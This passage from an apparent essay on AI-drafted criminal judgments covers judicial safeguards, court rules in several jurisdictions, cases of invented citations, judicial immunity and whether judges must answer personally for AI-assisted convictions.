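The easiest safeguard is to have the judge record a verdict and a penalty before opening the draft. Taiwan's shelved program required only the verdict. The record would protect the judge's first decision and let the court measure the draft's influence afterwards. If judges later changed 15% of their penalties, and nearly every change moved towards the draft, the court would have good evidence of anchoring. The method would do little against false details in the draft, and it would work badly if the judge had already read an AI summary of the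 case.

A court that asks for a draft acquittal alongside the conviction should show the judge the two drafts in random order. The acquittal would have to be a serious attempt, because a weak one would make the conviction look stronger than it was. Two drafts can't cover the range of possible penalties, so it seems better for the judge to record their own figure before seeing a draft.

A court could directly measure how often judges catch errors by planting some in the drafts. Airport security teams do something similar when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. The court could put a confession the defendant never made into one draft, the wrong drug weight into another, and leave the defence's main argument out of a third. The court should report the results for each type of error separately, because judges may catch nearly every wrong weight but miss most omissions.

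One judge's score would be imprecise. If a judge caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. With 400 errors across the whole court, the margin would shrink to about 5 points. It is safest to start with closed cases, since a planted confession must never end up in a real judgment. Judges who know about the test will probably read more carefully than usual, which is good for the accused but means the test will overstate their usual catch rate.

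Caseload limits protect the time for review, but they reduce the savings that justified the software. A court could set the limits by giving judges different numbers of test drafts and finding the number at which they begin to miss more errors. A limit based on a guess might be too strict for guilty pleas and too loose for contested cases.

Some researchers would also improve the software. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) start from the view that there are limits to what a human judge can do. They test whether requiring an AI clerk to reason within established legal doctrine restrains it from introducing ideological bias. If it does, e in the formula would fall, and judges would have fewer errors to catch.

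Finally, courts could publish how often judges change drafts, with separate figures for the facts, the offence, the verdict and the penalty. A single percentage would be easy to misread, and easier to inflate with trivial edits, because correcting a comma and changing the verdict would both count as changes.

Even those figures need a baseline. In Dane County, a judge's decisions differed from the score in 24.5% of cases when the judge had seen it and 30.1% when the judge had not. The first figure alone would make the judge look fairly independent. A court could make the same comparison by withholding drafts in a random share of cases and publishing the verdicts and sentences for both groups.

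## What laws and court rules let AI write

A judge's skill at reviewing AI drafts matters only where the rules let judges ask for them. Quebec's courts tell judges not to let AI write the reasons for a decision, while China's highest court encourages courts to use it for drafting. Most other rules fall between these two, and some don't make clear whether judges may use AI to draft.

Suppose a judge finds a defendant guilty of possessing 5 grams of heroin, then asks an AI system for the full reasons and a proposed sentence. The system would have to read the file, summarise the evidence, explain why that evidence proves the offence and choose a penalty. It would mostly be drafting when it wrote the reasons, since the judge has already decided guilt, but it would be making a new decision when it chose the penalty. A rule can allow some of these steps and forbid others.

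| Rules | Status | Full reasons for guilt | Proposed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec's guidelines | Recommendations, 2026 | No | No |
| India's draft regulations | Not in force | Unclear | No |
| Thailand's recommendations | Non-binding, 2025 | A preliminary draft at most | Probably not |
| Guidance in England and Wales | Guidance, October 2025 version | Discouraged | Discouraged |
| EU AI Act | Binding from 2 December 2027 for these systems | Yes, if the system meets the high-risk rules | Yes, on the same terms |
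| China's opinion | Court policy, 2022 | Encouraged, as a reference for the judge | Yes, as a reference |

### Quebec's ban and the judgment before it

In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment cited cases that did not exist. The judge had ordered payment of more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case, and the defendants have appealed, according to National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*. *AI can't be trusted for decision-making in the courtroom* (Charbonneau, 2026) quotes the law professor Robert Diab on the appeal. The defendants claim that the judge relied on an invented case for a rule that does not exist, and on testimony that nobody gave. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, though some commentators state it as fact.

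The episode made Quebec's work on rules more urgent, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). In September, the province's four levels of court announced common guidelines. These prohibit using AI where doing so has the effect of "formulating the reasons for a decision", determining the outcome, assessing credibility or interpreting disputed facts.

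Both of the heroin judge's requests are therefore not allowed. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* lists the uses that remain. The system could put in date order the facts that the judge had already identified, or describe what a police officer said about finding the heroin, but it could not assess whether the officer's account was relevant or believable. Judges should not enter identifiable details, notes on a current case or draft judgments. The judge could not even use AI to correct the grammar in reasons the judge had written alone.

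Toronto lawyer Dmitry Shniger accepts that judges should do the judging but thinks Quebec's guidelines leave them almost nothing to use AI for. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), he argues that limiting AI to neutral summaries wastes its ability to point out inconsistencies. This limit puts defendants at a disadvantage because it stops judges from asking AI for the facts that do not fit a verdict.

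The courts' caution may be temporary. They had no approved, secure AI tool when they wrote the guidelines, and they plan to revise the guidelines as tools become available. The Superior Court of Québec had already tested AI agents with 22 volunteer judges between December 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026).

### What happens if a Canadian judge breaks the rules

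Quebec's guidelines are strict, but they have little force. The courts describe them as recommendations, judges do not have to disclose AI use, and there is no stated penalty. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, Lee (2026) points out that the only reliable sign of AI use is a false citation. As models invent fewer cases, defendants will lose that sign, and the ban will be hardest to enforce against the most convincing drafts.

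A defendant who did find out would have to appeal. Lee, a defence lawyer, describes *Cojocaru*, a case in which a trial judge had copied large parts of one side's submissions almost word for word. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying invalidates a judgment only if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not decided the issues independently. Lee thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. That seems right if the judge in the heroin case signed the draft unread, but a judgment might well pass if the judge had decided on guilt first and then checked every sentence of the draft.

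A Quebec court has been stricter with an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties choose. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), a judge of the Cour supérieure du Québec cancelled an award that the arbitrator had used AI to draft. Non-existent and wrongly cited authorities had revealed the AI use. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the judge held that decision-makers cannot delegate the writing of reasons to AI or to anyone else. If that principle applied to criminal courts, the heroin conviction could be overturned even if every fact in it was correct. But the ruling also rested on the parties' right to choose their arbitrator, and defendants have no similar right to choose their judge.

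Canada's federally appointed judges, including those of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal, also have guidelines from the Canadian Judicial Council. According to *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (Vernier, 2026), the October 2026 edition prohibits judges from using AI to decide guilt or sentence, but lets them use it to identify the usual range of sentences if they verify the answer independently. The judge in the heroin case could ask AI what sentences courts usually impose, but not what sentence this defendant should get. If the usual range is narrow, the answers to those two questions will be almost the same.

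The Council also lets judges use AI to improve the form of text they have written, whereas Quebec's guidelines exclude draft judgments. A Superior Court judge could therefore follow one set of guidelines and breach the other. Under the Council's approach, individual judges do not usually have to disclose that they used AI, just as they do not have to disclose help from a law clerk or a spellchecker. Courts, however, must be ready to explain which systems they use and how they evaluated them (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*).

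Japan's Supreme Court also opposes using generative AI to draft judgments or analyse evidence. According to GovInsider's *‘Justice is human’*, the court's reason is that systems trained on past data cannot reproduce the context-aware reasoning that judging requires.

### India's draft and the word "alone"

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) are still a draft. The court published them on 3 June and took comments until 15 July. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that an association of Supreme Court lawyers urged caution. The Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft in late November. Even after adoption, each High Court's chief justice would decide when the rules took effect in the lower courts under that High Court, so defendants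 in neighbouring states could face different rules.

The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) reports that the draft forbids using AI to reach judgments, set sentences or decide whether witnesses are credible. That would rule out the AI-proposed sentence in the heroin case, but it is less clear whether the draft forbids the AI-written reasons. It bars courts from reaching an outcome "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone" or solely from AI-generated material, and the heroin judge decided on guilt before asking the AI for anything. Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* reports that the draft also permits AI-assisted drafting. A judge could argue that writing up a settled verdict is drafting, and a critic could reply that the reasons are part of the judgment.

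Under the draft, anyone who uses AI output in court would have to take reasonable care to verify it, but the responsible officer could skip verification by recording reasons in writing. This exception could matter a great deal in the heroin case, because India sets a higher maximum sentence above 5 grams. If the AI-written judgment gave the weight as 5.2 grams and the laboratory certificate gave 4.8, the error would raise the maximum from one year in prison to ten. A judge who skipped the check and recorded a heavy workload as the reason might still have complied with the verification rule. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the draft's definition of "human-in-the-loop", which makes human verification mandatory.

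Another provision restricts opaque systems in high-risk uses that affect personal liberty. A heroin conviction affects liberty, and nobody can fully trace how a language model produces its text. However, the draft treats a system as explainable if it can give an understandable account of its reasoning on request. A language model can write such an account whether or not the account is true.

Officers who breached the draft rules could not escape accountability by blaming an opaque system or a hallucination. Conventus Law adds that the draft covers how courts must disclose AI-generated material and what remedies may be available if a prohibited use causes harm.

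### Thailand and England leave more to the judge

On 19 September 2025, the president of Thailand's Supreme Court issued recommendations on AI for judges and court staff. Judges and staff may use AI for preliminary drafting, such as summarising the facts relevant to a ruling, if they verify the result. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Thailand* (2026), judges may not use it to assess or predict disputed issues in order to decide a case, or let it influence their discretion. A proposed sentence would almost certainly influence the heroin judge's discretion. The reasons might count as preliminary drafting, especially since the judge had already decided on guilt, but a full set of reasons goes well beyond a summary of facts.

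The judge would also have to keep the defendant's personal data out of the system and disclose the use of AI. The recommendations are not binding, and nobody had publicly reported a sanction by June 2026. Lawyers, by contrast, risk up to six months in prison for contempt if they file AI-generated text in Thailand's Civil Court without marking it.

The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales neither bans nor encourages using AI to draft judgments. It says that AI may be useful for summarising long texts, but advises against using it for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify. Reasons for a conviction are largely legal analysis, so the guidance discourages the request made by the judge in the heroin case without forbidding it. The judge could more safely ask for a summary of the file, though not from a public chatbot, because judges should not give such chatbots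 any information that is not already public.

Judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name, but they generally do not have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. The defendant would therefore probably never learn that AI had written part of it. The guidance sets no penalty of its own, so the remedies would be an ordinary appeal and perhaps a complaint about the judge's conduct.

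The government also plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants that would summarise documents, research the law and identify cases ready for trial. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the Ministry of Justice will test them in "highly controlled" environments and has promised that AI will play no role in judicial decisions. That promise is hardest to keep for the summaries, because what they leave out could influence the verdict, as in Shenzhen. Andrew Thomas, of the Criminal Bar Association, wants clear guidance on safe use, and the tests could show what it should cover.

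### The EU's high-risk category

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that make or use them. It classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help judges in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or in applying the law to a particular case. A system that writes reasons for a heroin conviction or proposes the sentence does this.

The category leaves out purely ancillary administrative work, such as removing names from judgments or handling messages between staff. Some systems that only improve work a person has already completed are also exempt. A judge who had written the reasons and wanted clearer wording could probably rely on this exemption, but not one who had written only "guilty" and wanted AI to write the reasons. The Rotterdam experiment, where AI helped to structure the reasons as well as word them, is a borderline case.

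The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027. From then, suppliers will have to build automatic logging into their systems, and courts will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An appeal can take longer, so courts would be wise to keep the logs until the appeal ends. Courts will also have to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. A convicted person will be able to ask what role the system played, which is much more than a defendant in Quebec or England can expect.

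A supplier that breaks these rules could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies. A breach would not by itself overturn the heroin conviction, because national law governs appeals.

The makers of ordinary chatbots did not necessarily intend them for deciding cases. A court that used one this way could take on the supplier's duties, including testing and technical documentation, which few courts could carry out.

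### China's encouragement

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court published an opinion that called for a largely complete AI system across the courts by 2025. The opinion supports tools that help generate legal documents, check them for errors and suggest relevant laws and similar cases. AI must not replace the judge's decision, however advanced the technology becomes, and judges may use its output only as a reference. They may choose whether to use AI and stop using it at any time, and they remain responsible for the decision.

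Both requests in the example seem permissible, as long as the judge treats the answers as suggestions. Shenzhen's drafting system follows the same approach. Courts must explain the functions and limits of their AI products to users, but the opinion does not require a judge to tell the accused about a particular draft. It also sets no specific penalty for a judge who accepts a draft unread. The freedom to ignore AI is hard to reconcile with reports that some judges must explain why they depart from it.

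China also shows how much can depend on the judge's checks. Under its criminal law, possessing heroin becomes a crime at 10 grams, and below that the police can impose a short detention, so nobody should be convicted of simple possession for 5 grams. If a judge asked for a draft convicting someone of that, a good system would question the request, but one that simply followed it would write persuasive reasons for a conviction that the law does not allow. The opinion would make the judge responsible for that mistake, but it does not tell the judge to check the threshold.

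### Oversight without instructions

Vague duties of this kind are common. India's draft requires human "review, supervision and verification", but its definition does not specify which documents the judge must compare. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, is more detailed. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Courts must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

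Under those requirements, the judge in the heroin case would have the power to disagree but might not have time to read the file. Article 14 also does not require the judge to open the laboratory certificate.

Quebec has more specific rules for the few uses it allows. Judges must check AI output against their notes, the recording, the transcript or the source document. They can also use an optional checklist to confirm that they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. This is close to recording a verdict before opening an AI draft.

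There are good reasons to keep the wording general. Checking a guilty plea backed by a clear laboratory certificate may take five minutes, while a dispute over drugs in a shared flat may require rereading all the testimony. A fixed list of checks could waste time in the first case and miss the important question in the second. A judge could also tick every box and then cite the list as proof of a careful review.

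Detailed instructions can threaten judicial independence too. An official who could prescribe how judges read a file could influence what they notice in it. Instructions also go out of date. A rule written in 2023 would probably have focused on invented citations, but for a judge using a better model, a polished draft that leaves out the defence may be the greater risk.

These arguments are stronger against a long checklist than against a few minimum requirements. A rule could require judges to record the verdict and sentence before seeing a draft, and to check the drug's weight and any confession against the original documents. Judges would still be free to weigh the evidence as they saw fit. If the heroin defendant appealed, the higher court could look for a dated entry made before the draft and compare the weight in the judgment with the certificate. Under a general duty of oversight,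 the court might have little evidence that the judge had checked the draft except the judge's word.

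## Why a judge should answer for each conviction

Nearly every court rule on AI holds the judge responsible for the judgment, however much of it software wrote, but few of these rules give a reason. The argument behind them runs roughly as follows:

1. A conviction condemns someone and may send them to prison.
2. The state therefore owes the convicted person someone who can answer for the conviction.
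3. Only someone who has weighed the reasons for and against it can do that.
4. Software cannot weigh reasons in this way, and it cannot bear the consequences of a mistake.
5. So a judge has to make each decision personally.

Answering for a decision means giving one's own reasons for it and facing the consequences if it was wrong. The philosopher Antony Duff made this idea central to the theory of criminal law. His *Answering for Crime* (2007) separates responsibility from liability. A driver who hits a cyclist has to answer for it, but can avoid blame by showing that the brakes failed without warning. Duff also thinks that a court does more in a trial than find out who did what. It calls the accused to answer a charge and, if it convicts them, tells them that they did wrong.

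Duff wrote mainly about defendants, but he also argued that people who call others to account must be ready to answer for their own conduct. If he is right, a court that makes a man explain two small bags of methamphetamine should be able to explain to him why it convicted him.

Each convicted person also needs an answer about the evidence in their own case, and only someone who has examined that evidence can give one. This supports the third premise, which is otherwise easy to doubt. Government ministers answer to parliament for decisions by officials they have never met, and a chief judge could do the same for a drafting program by publishing its error rate and apologising for its mistakes. In the earlier example, 9,600 people pleaded guilty after a field test, and 100 of them were innocent. The chief judge could truthfully tell all of them that 99% of the convictions were right, but this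 would not tell any of them whether the evidence in their own case supported the conviction.

The fourth premise claims both that a program cannot weigh reasons and that it cannot answer for what it does. The first claim is getting harder to defend, because current models can list the evidence on both sides, notice gaps and apply a legal test more reliably than many judges. Philosophers may argue for a long time about whether this counts as weighing reasons. The second claim looks safer. Nobody can question a program under oath or remove it from office, and its developer may have withdrawn that version before an appeal begins. A court can stop using a program, but a wrongly convicted person would hardly regard this as the program answering for what it did.

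The case for a human judge doesn't depend on judges reasoning better than software or writing every word of a judgment. A judge who has decided on a conviction and a sentence can adopt a draft that accurately gives the reasons for them.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

A statement that the judge "remains responsible" can refer to four different things.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | Who can demand it | Does judicial immunity in the United States block it? |
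|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Explaining the decision and accepting blame for carelessness | The convicted person and the public | No |
| Professional discipline | A warning, suspension or removal from office | A body that oversees judges | No |
| Legal liability | Paying damages | The convicted person, by suing the judge | Yes |
| Correction on appeal | Changing or cancelling the judgment | The convicted person, by appealing | No |

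Overturning a conviction is separate from disciplining the judge who entered it. The Texas court that overturned Amy Albritton's conviction did not have to find that the original judge had done anything wrong. A disciplinary body could also punish a careless judge and leave the wrongful conviction in place. Two rulings in the summer of 2026 show how this separation works when someone suspects a judge of using AI.

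### The Nevada immunity ruling

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in a Nevada family court, filed five motions with Judge Mari Parlade. Parlade denied all five in a single document and called them frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules required, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". According to Yona in *No Can Sue*, Phillips said the motions did contain the phrase, but not in capital letters. He concluded that AI had reviewed them and that Parlade had not checked the result.

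This is weak evidence, because a clerk who applied the rule literally might reject a heading with the wrong capitalization, just as a simple text search might. Berman (2026) observes in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* that no fact in the federal decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI at all.

Phillips sued Parlade in federal court. American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a judge who relied "wholly on artificial intelligence", without any human thought, had not performed a judicial act and had acted without jurisdiction.

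On 12 August 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case without deciding whether Parlade had used AI. Courts identify a judicial act by asking whether it is a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealings with the judge in an official capacity. Navarro reasoned that issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function and that the dispute concerned Phillips's own pending case. Nobody had alleged that anything happened outside chambers. Phillips also cited no authority for the claim that Parlade lacked jurisdiction. Navarro dismissed the case with prejudice, so Phillips cannot bring the same claim again.

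Navarro's test depends on the kind of act, not on how much thought went into it. This is sensible because if immunity depended on the quality of a judge's thinking, anyone who lost a case could sue by alleging that the judge had not thought about it. But the result is odd. In law the ruling was Parlade's own act even if a machine made it, and she would owe no damages for it. By the same reasoning, a man who spent six months in prison because a judge signed an unread AI draft could not get damages from that judge.

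He would still have other options. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, points out in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (2026) that people can raise such objections on appeal, by petitioning a higher court for an order to the judge, or in disciplinary proceedings. A judge with immunity is also still morally responsible, though he or she may be slow to accept it. The two American judges who withdrew orders containing invented material in 2025 explained how AI had been involved only after a senator wrote to them.

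Judges can also face public criticism. In February 2026 a federal appeal court noted that a trial judge had told a newspaper about using AI in a Texas election case. The court quoted the same senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). It did not know whether the interview concerned the case before it.

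Judicial immunity developed in England as appeals became available. Before then, a losing party could ask another court to annul the judgment and fine the judge. Losing parties had less need to pursue judges personally once appeals gave them a better remedy. This arrangement works badly for drug defendants who plead guilty, because appeals rarely uncover errors in their cases. Compensation from the state would help them without making judges afraid of being sued.

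### Justice Opperman on delegation

Twelve days before the Nevada ruling, three judges in Johannesburg decided a family dispute that raised the same suspicion. A father wanted to move two children to a cheaper school. An acting judge (a lawyer sitting temporarily on the court) ruled that the children should stay where they were, and later let that order take effect while the father tried to appeal.

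The father's lawyers then checked the later judgment and listed 11 discrepancies. Some real cases had the wrong citation, and some quotations came from cases other than those cited. In five paragraphs, the judgment cited an authority that did not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA".

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), three judges of the High Court of South Africa unanimously dismissed the father's appeal. Two of them found the order correct and declined to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote a separate judgment. Opperman considered AI the "most plausible explanation" for the invented case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because that judge had not yet had a chance to respond.

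Opperman distinguished between AI as an assistant and AI as a decision-maker. An assistant may summarise, research, edit and help with drafting if the judge checks its work and remains responsible for the judgment. But if the evidence had shown that "the true decision maker was a machine", Opperman would have found a breach of section 34 of South Africa's constitution, which gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court. Handing the decision to a machine would also break the judge's oath of office.

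The law firm Webber Wentzel examines this passage in *The right to a human judge*. The passage does not bind other courts, because the case did not depend on it. The firm also thinks the right would be very hard to enforce, because judges' deliberations are confidential and South African courts presume that judges keep their oath unless there is strong evidence that they did not. Even a fake citation would not prove that AI made the decision, since a judge might decide alone and then carelessly rely on AI to find supporting cases. South Africa's draft AI policy would reportedly require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI, which would at least give an appeal court something to test.

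Opperman decided the question again for the parties, using real cases, and reached the same result. Opperman also planned to send the judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, so that it could investigate possible misconduct by the acting judge. Opperman objected to simply no longer appointing someone as an acting judge, because this puts no findings on the public record and does not protect the public from a lawyer who goes on practising.

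India's Supreme Court took a harder line in a company case on 2 July 2026, which Opperman quotes. It held that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the outcome. This gives judges a strong reason to check citations. But in a drug case, under this rule, a single fake citation would cancel a conviction based on a sound laboratory report and a genuine confession, and the accused might wait in jail for a second trial. When the facts are not in dispute, as with a fake case cited on a point of law, Opperman's approach of deciding the case again using real law seems better. If the invented material concerns evidence, a new trial is safer.

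### Assistants who write judgments

Judges have long used human assistants, so it may seem inconsistent to object when the assistant is a program. A South African arbitration shows to what extent the two are comparable.

In 1999 Peter Reynolds, an attorney with some forty years' experience, arbitrated a dispute over the sale of a pharmaceutical benefits business for about 49 million rand and rejected both sides' claims. According to the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa in *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), the sellers went to court over alleged errors in the award. When they later saw the fee records of Reynolds and his assistant, Dario Milo, they added a claim that the award was really Milo's.

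Milo, now a partner at Webber Wentzel, says in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026) that he wrote the first draft from Reynolds's views and directions, and that Reynolds then restructured it and made substantive edits. The appeal court found no misconduct, partly because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. It held that the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

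Courts can reasonably cite this case in favour of drafting by an assistant, human or otherwise, who follows the decision-maker's instructions. It gives less support for using such drafts in criminal convictions. The sellers had to meet a very demanding test, under which even a gross mistake counted as misconduct only if it suggested something like dishonesty. The parties to an arbitration also agree to the process, whereas someone accused of a drug offence does not choose the judge or the judge's assistants.

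A dispute in Taiwan shows what can happen without such instructions. Drafting judgments is not an official duty of judges' assistants there, but it has become a core task for some. Wang (2026), in *Judicial Reform Foundation Calls for Institutionalizing Judge Assistants' Drafting of Judgments*, reports the foundation's claim that some judges give assistants entire case files, let them form an opinion and write the judgment, and then issue the draft as the ruling. The foundation called this outsourcing the trial and wanted courts to prohibit it.

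The foundation also wanted the law to permit ordinary drafting if the judge first gave the assistant the key points of the ruling and the reasons for it, and the assistant recorded them and kept a full edit history that an outsider could verify. According to the news site Newtalk (2026), assistants had become worried when legislators took up an earlier version of the proposal, and the foundation responded by calling for better protection of the assistants' working conditions.

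The best reply to the comparison with assistants is that a judge who signs a decision an assistant made can't answer for it any better than one who signs a program's decision. Copying from a party creates a similar doubt. In July 2026 the Hong Kong Bar Association warned that when judges copy, people may question whether they considered the facts independently, and that some cases may need a retrial.

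Anyone who accepts this reply has to apply it to existing practice too. The Taichung judge who adopted the prosecutor's answer to a man's denial may have considered it carefully, but an outsider can't tell from the judgment. This problem predates AI, and courts could apply the foundation's proposed rules to drafts by both people and AI. The rules would be easier to follow with software than with an overworked assistant, since software can save every version automatically.

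### Blame without control

If a judge has three minutes to approve a draft, making that judge answer for it may only provide someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, despite having had little control over it, and so protect the system's reputation.

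One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close. Early accounts blamed the operators for misunderstanding the situation. A judge who sees only the software's summary and not the file is in a similar position, because the summary may give no sign that anything is missing.

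This is a serious objection to making judges sign drafts that they have no real chance to check. It is a weaker objection to the argument for answerability, which requires the judge to have made the decision and not only signed the draft. Judges can answer for a conviction only if they have the time, information and power to review it meaningfully, so a court that wants to hold them responsible has to provide these.

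Judges should also be able to refuse to sign a conviction until they have seen the file, without harming their careers. A Russian justice of the peace with 490 cases a month could not read every file closely, so refusing to sign would create a backlog. But the backlog would show how many judges the court needed, which rushed signatures hide.

### A machine that makes fewer mistakes

Suppose 1,000 innocent people face drug charges. If judges would wrongly convict 100 of them and software only 20, insisting on human judges would mean 80 more wrongful convictions. Having someone who could answer for those convictions might be little comfort to the people convicted.

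Volokh defended AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argued that people should assess an AI judge by its results, not by how it reaches them. Evaluators would compare opinions written by humans and by AI without knowing which was which. If the AI's opinions were at least as persuasive as an average judge's, he thought there would be a good case for letting it decide. He pointed out that we already assess human judges largely by their written opinions, because nobody can observe their reasoning directly.

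Persuasiveness is a poor measure of whether a drug conviction is correct. Annie Dookhan's false drug certificates could have supported persuasive opinions. To measure correctness, evaluators would have to know which defendants were guilty, and in most cases nobody knows that.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered several possible grounds for such a right, including that people need a human decision-maker to take part in the process, receive reasons or get individual treatment. Huq argued that none justified a general right. Human decisions can be biased and hard to explain too, and people can test a machine in ways they cannot test an official. Huq suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better.

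Huq's argument covers many kinds of government decisions and is persuasive for some of them. Someone applying for a permit may care mainly about getting a quick and correct answer. A conviction is different because it also condemns the person, and the argument from answerability starts from that difference. Still, it would be hard to tell an innocent prisoner that this difference justified a higher risk of being convicted.

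Courts may not have to choose, because they could convict only when the judge and the software both find the defendant guilty. In the example, the software alone would convict 20 innocent people. The joint rule would convict all 20 if the judge also found each of them guilty, and fewer if the judge acquitted any. As long as the judge decides before seeing the software's answer, the joint rule can therefore never convict more innocent people than the software alone. Everyone convicted would also have a judge who could answer for the decision.

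More guilty people would go free under the joint rule. If the judge and the software each acquitted 3% of the 9,000 guilty defendants, or 270 people, the joint rule could acquit up to 540. A court could reduce this number by sending disagreements to a second judge instead of acquitting automatically, but some of the 80 innocent people might then be convicted after all. Letting software block a conviction does not raise the same problem as letting it convict, because an acquittal does not condemn the accused. Victims may be owed an explanation of an acquittal, but a simple possession case usually has no individual victim, and the judge could explain the acquittal anyway.

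The joint rule also requires enough judges. If a court had so few judges that innocent people would wait months in jail to see one, the accuracy objection would become much stronger. No principle about answerability seems important enough to justify an unlimited number of wrongful convictions. But a court would need good evidence that its software made fewer mistakes in ordinary drug cases, and nobody has published such evidence.

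### Who else should answer

Several other people can cause or prevent an error in a drafted conviction. They should answer for the parts they control.

The developer should explain how it tested the software, which faults it knew about and what each update changed. If an update treats the total weight of a powder as pure drug, no single judge would see the pattern of errors, so the developer is in the best position to find the fault and warn every court that uses the program.

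The court administration chooses the software, sets caseloads and decides whether judges see the original documents. If it buys a drafting tool and then doubles each judge's caseload, it should answer for the errors that follow. The prosecutor should answer for the file, including any missing laboratory report or omitted evidence that would have helped the defence.

Sharing responsibility may leave nobody responsible, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. Something like this happened in Harris County, where laboratory results that could have cleared people sat for years in the prosecutors' inbox, and everyone could point to someone else who was supposed to act.

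A judge can also blame the wrong person. In parts of the judgment in *FJL v TGO*, the acting judge named the mother's junior lawyer, K. Mitchell, as the source of incorrect references. Lawyers for both sides agreed that she had supplied none of them. Opperman noted that the matter had caused Mitchell great distress. A log of where each reference came from would have shown at once that she was not the source.

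Others can share the blame for an error in a conviction without reducing the judge's duty to explain the decision. If the software misread a weight and the administration left no time to check it, the judge deserves less blame than one who had time to check. The developer can explain the fault, but the judge still has to explain to the convicted man why the court believed he knew about the drugs. Opperman gives another reason to hold judges to a high standard. When a lawyer cites a fake case, the other side can expose it before the court decides, but a judge's own fabrications do not face that scrutiny until after the ruling.

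### The unread laboratory report

In an invented case under Taiwanese law, a man pleads guilty to possessing methamphetamine. The software's draft gives the pure weight as 21 grams, above the 20-gram threshold, and proposes seven months in prison. The judge reads every line of the draft, finds it convincing and signs it without opening the laboratory report in the file.

Suppose the report records 21 grams of powder at 70% purity. That is only 14.7 grams of pure methamphetamine, so the judge has convicted the man of the wrong offence and wrongly assumed a six-month minimum sentence. An appeal court can correct this if someone notices in time. The developer should answer for the misreading, and so should the prosecutor if the charge contained the same mistake. The judge is also to blame, because checking one page would have revealed the mistake. A disciplinary body might reasonably give a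 warning for one such lapse and treat repeated lapses more seriously. Under a rule like Nevada's, the man could not sue the judge for damages.

If the system had shown the judge only a summary and allowed three minutes for the case, much of the blame would shift to the court administration, though the judge could still have refused to sign.

Now suppose that a dishonest chemist invented the figure of 21 grams. Reading the report would not have revealed this, so the chemist is to blame for the wrongful conviction. A judge who had read it could still answer for the decision in Duff's sense, by explaining what the report said and why it seemed reliable. The judge who never opened it could not give that explanation, and was careless even though reading it would not have changed the verdict.

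Finally, suppose the report is genuine and confirms the 21 grams. The offence is correct, seven months is a lawful sentence, and an appeal court would probably find nothing to change. But if the man asked how the court knew the pure weight, the judge, who had not read the report, could say only that it was in the draft. Reading the report might not have changed the sentence, but it would have let the judge show him where the weight was recorded.
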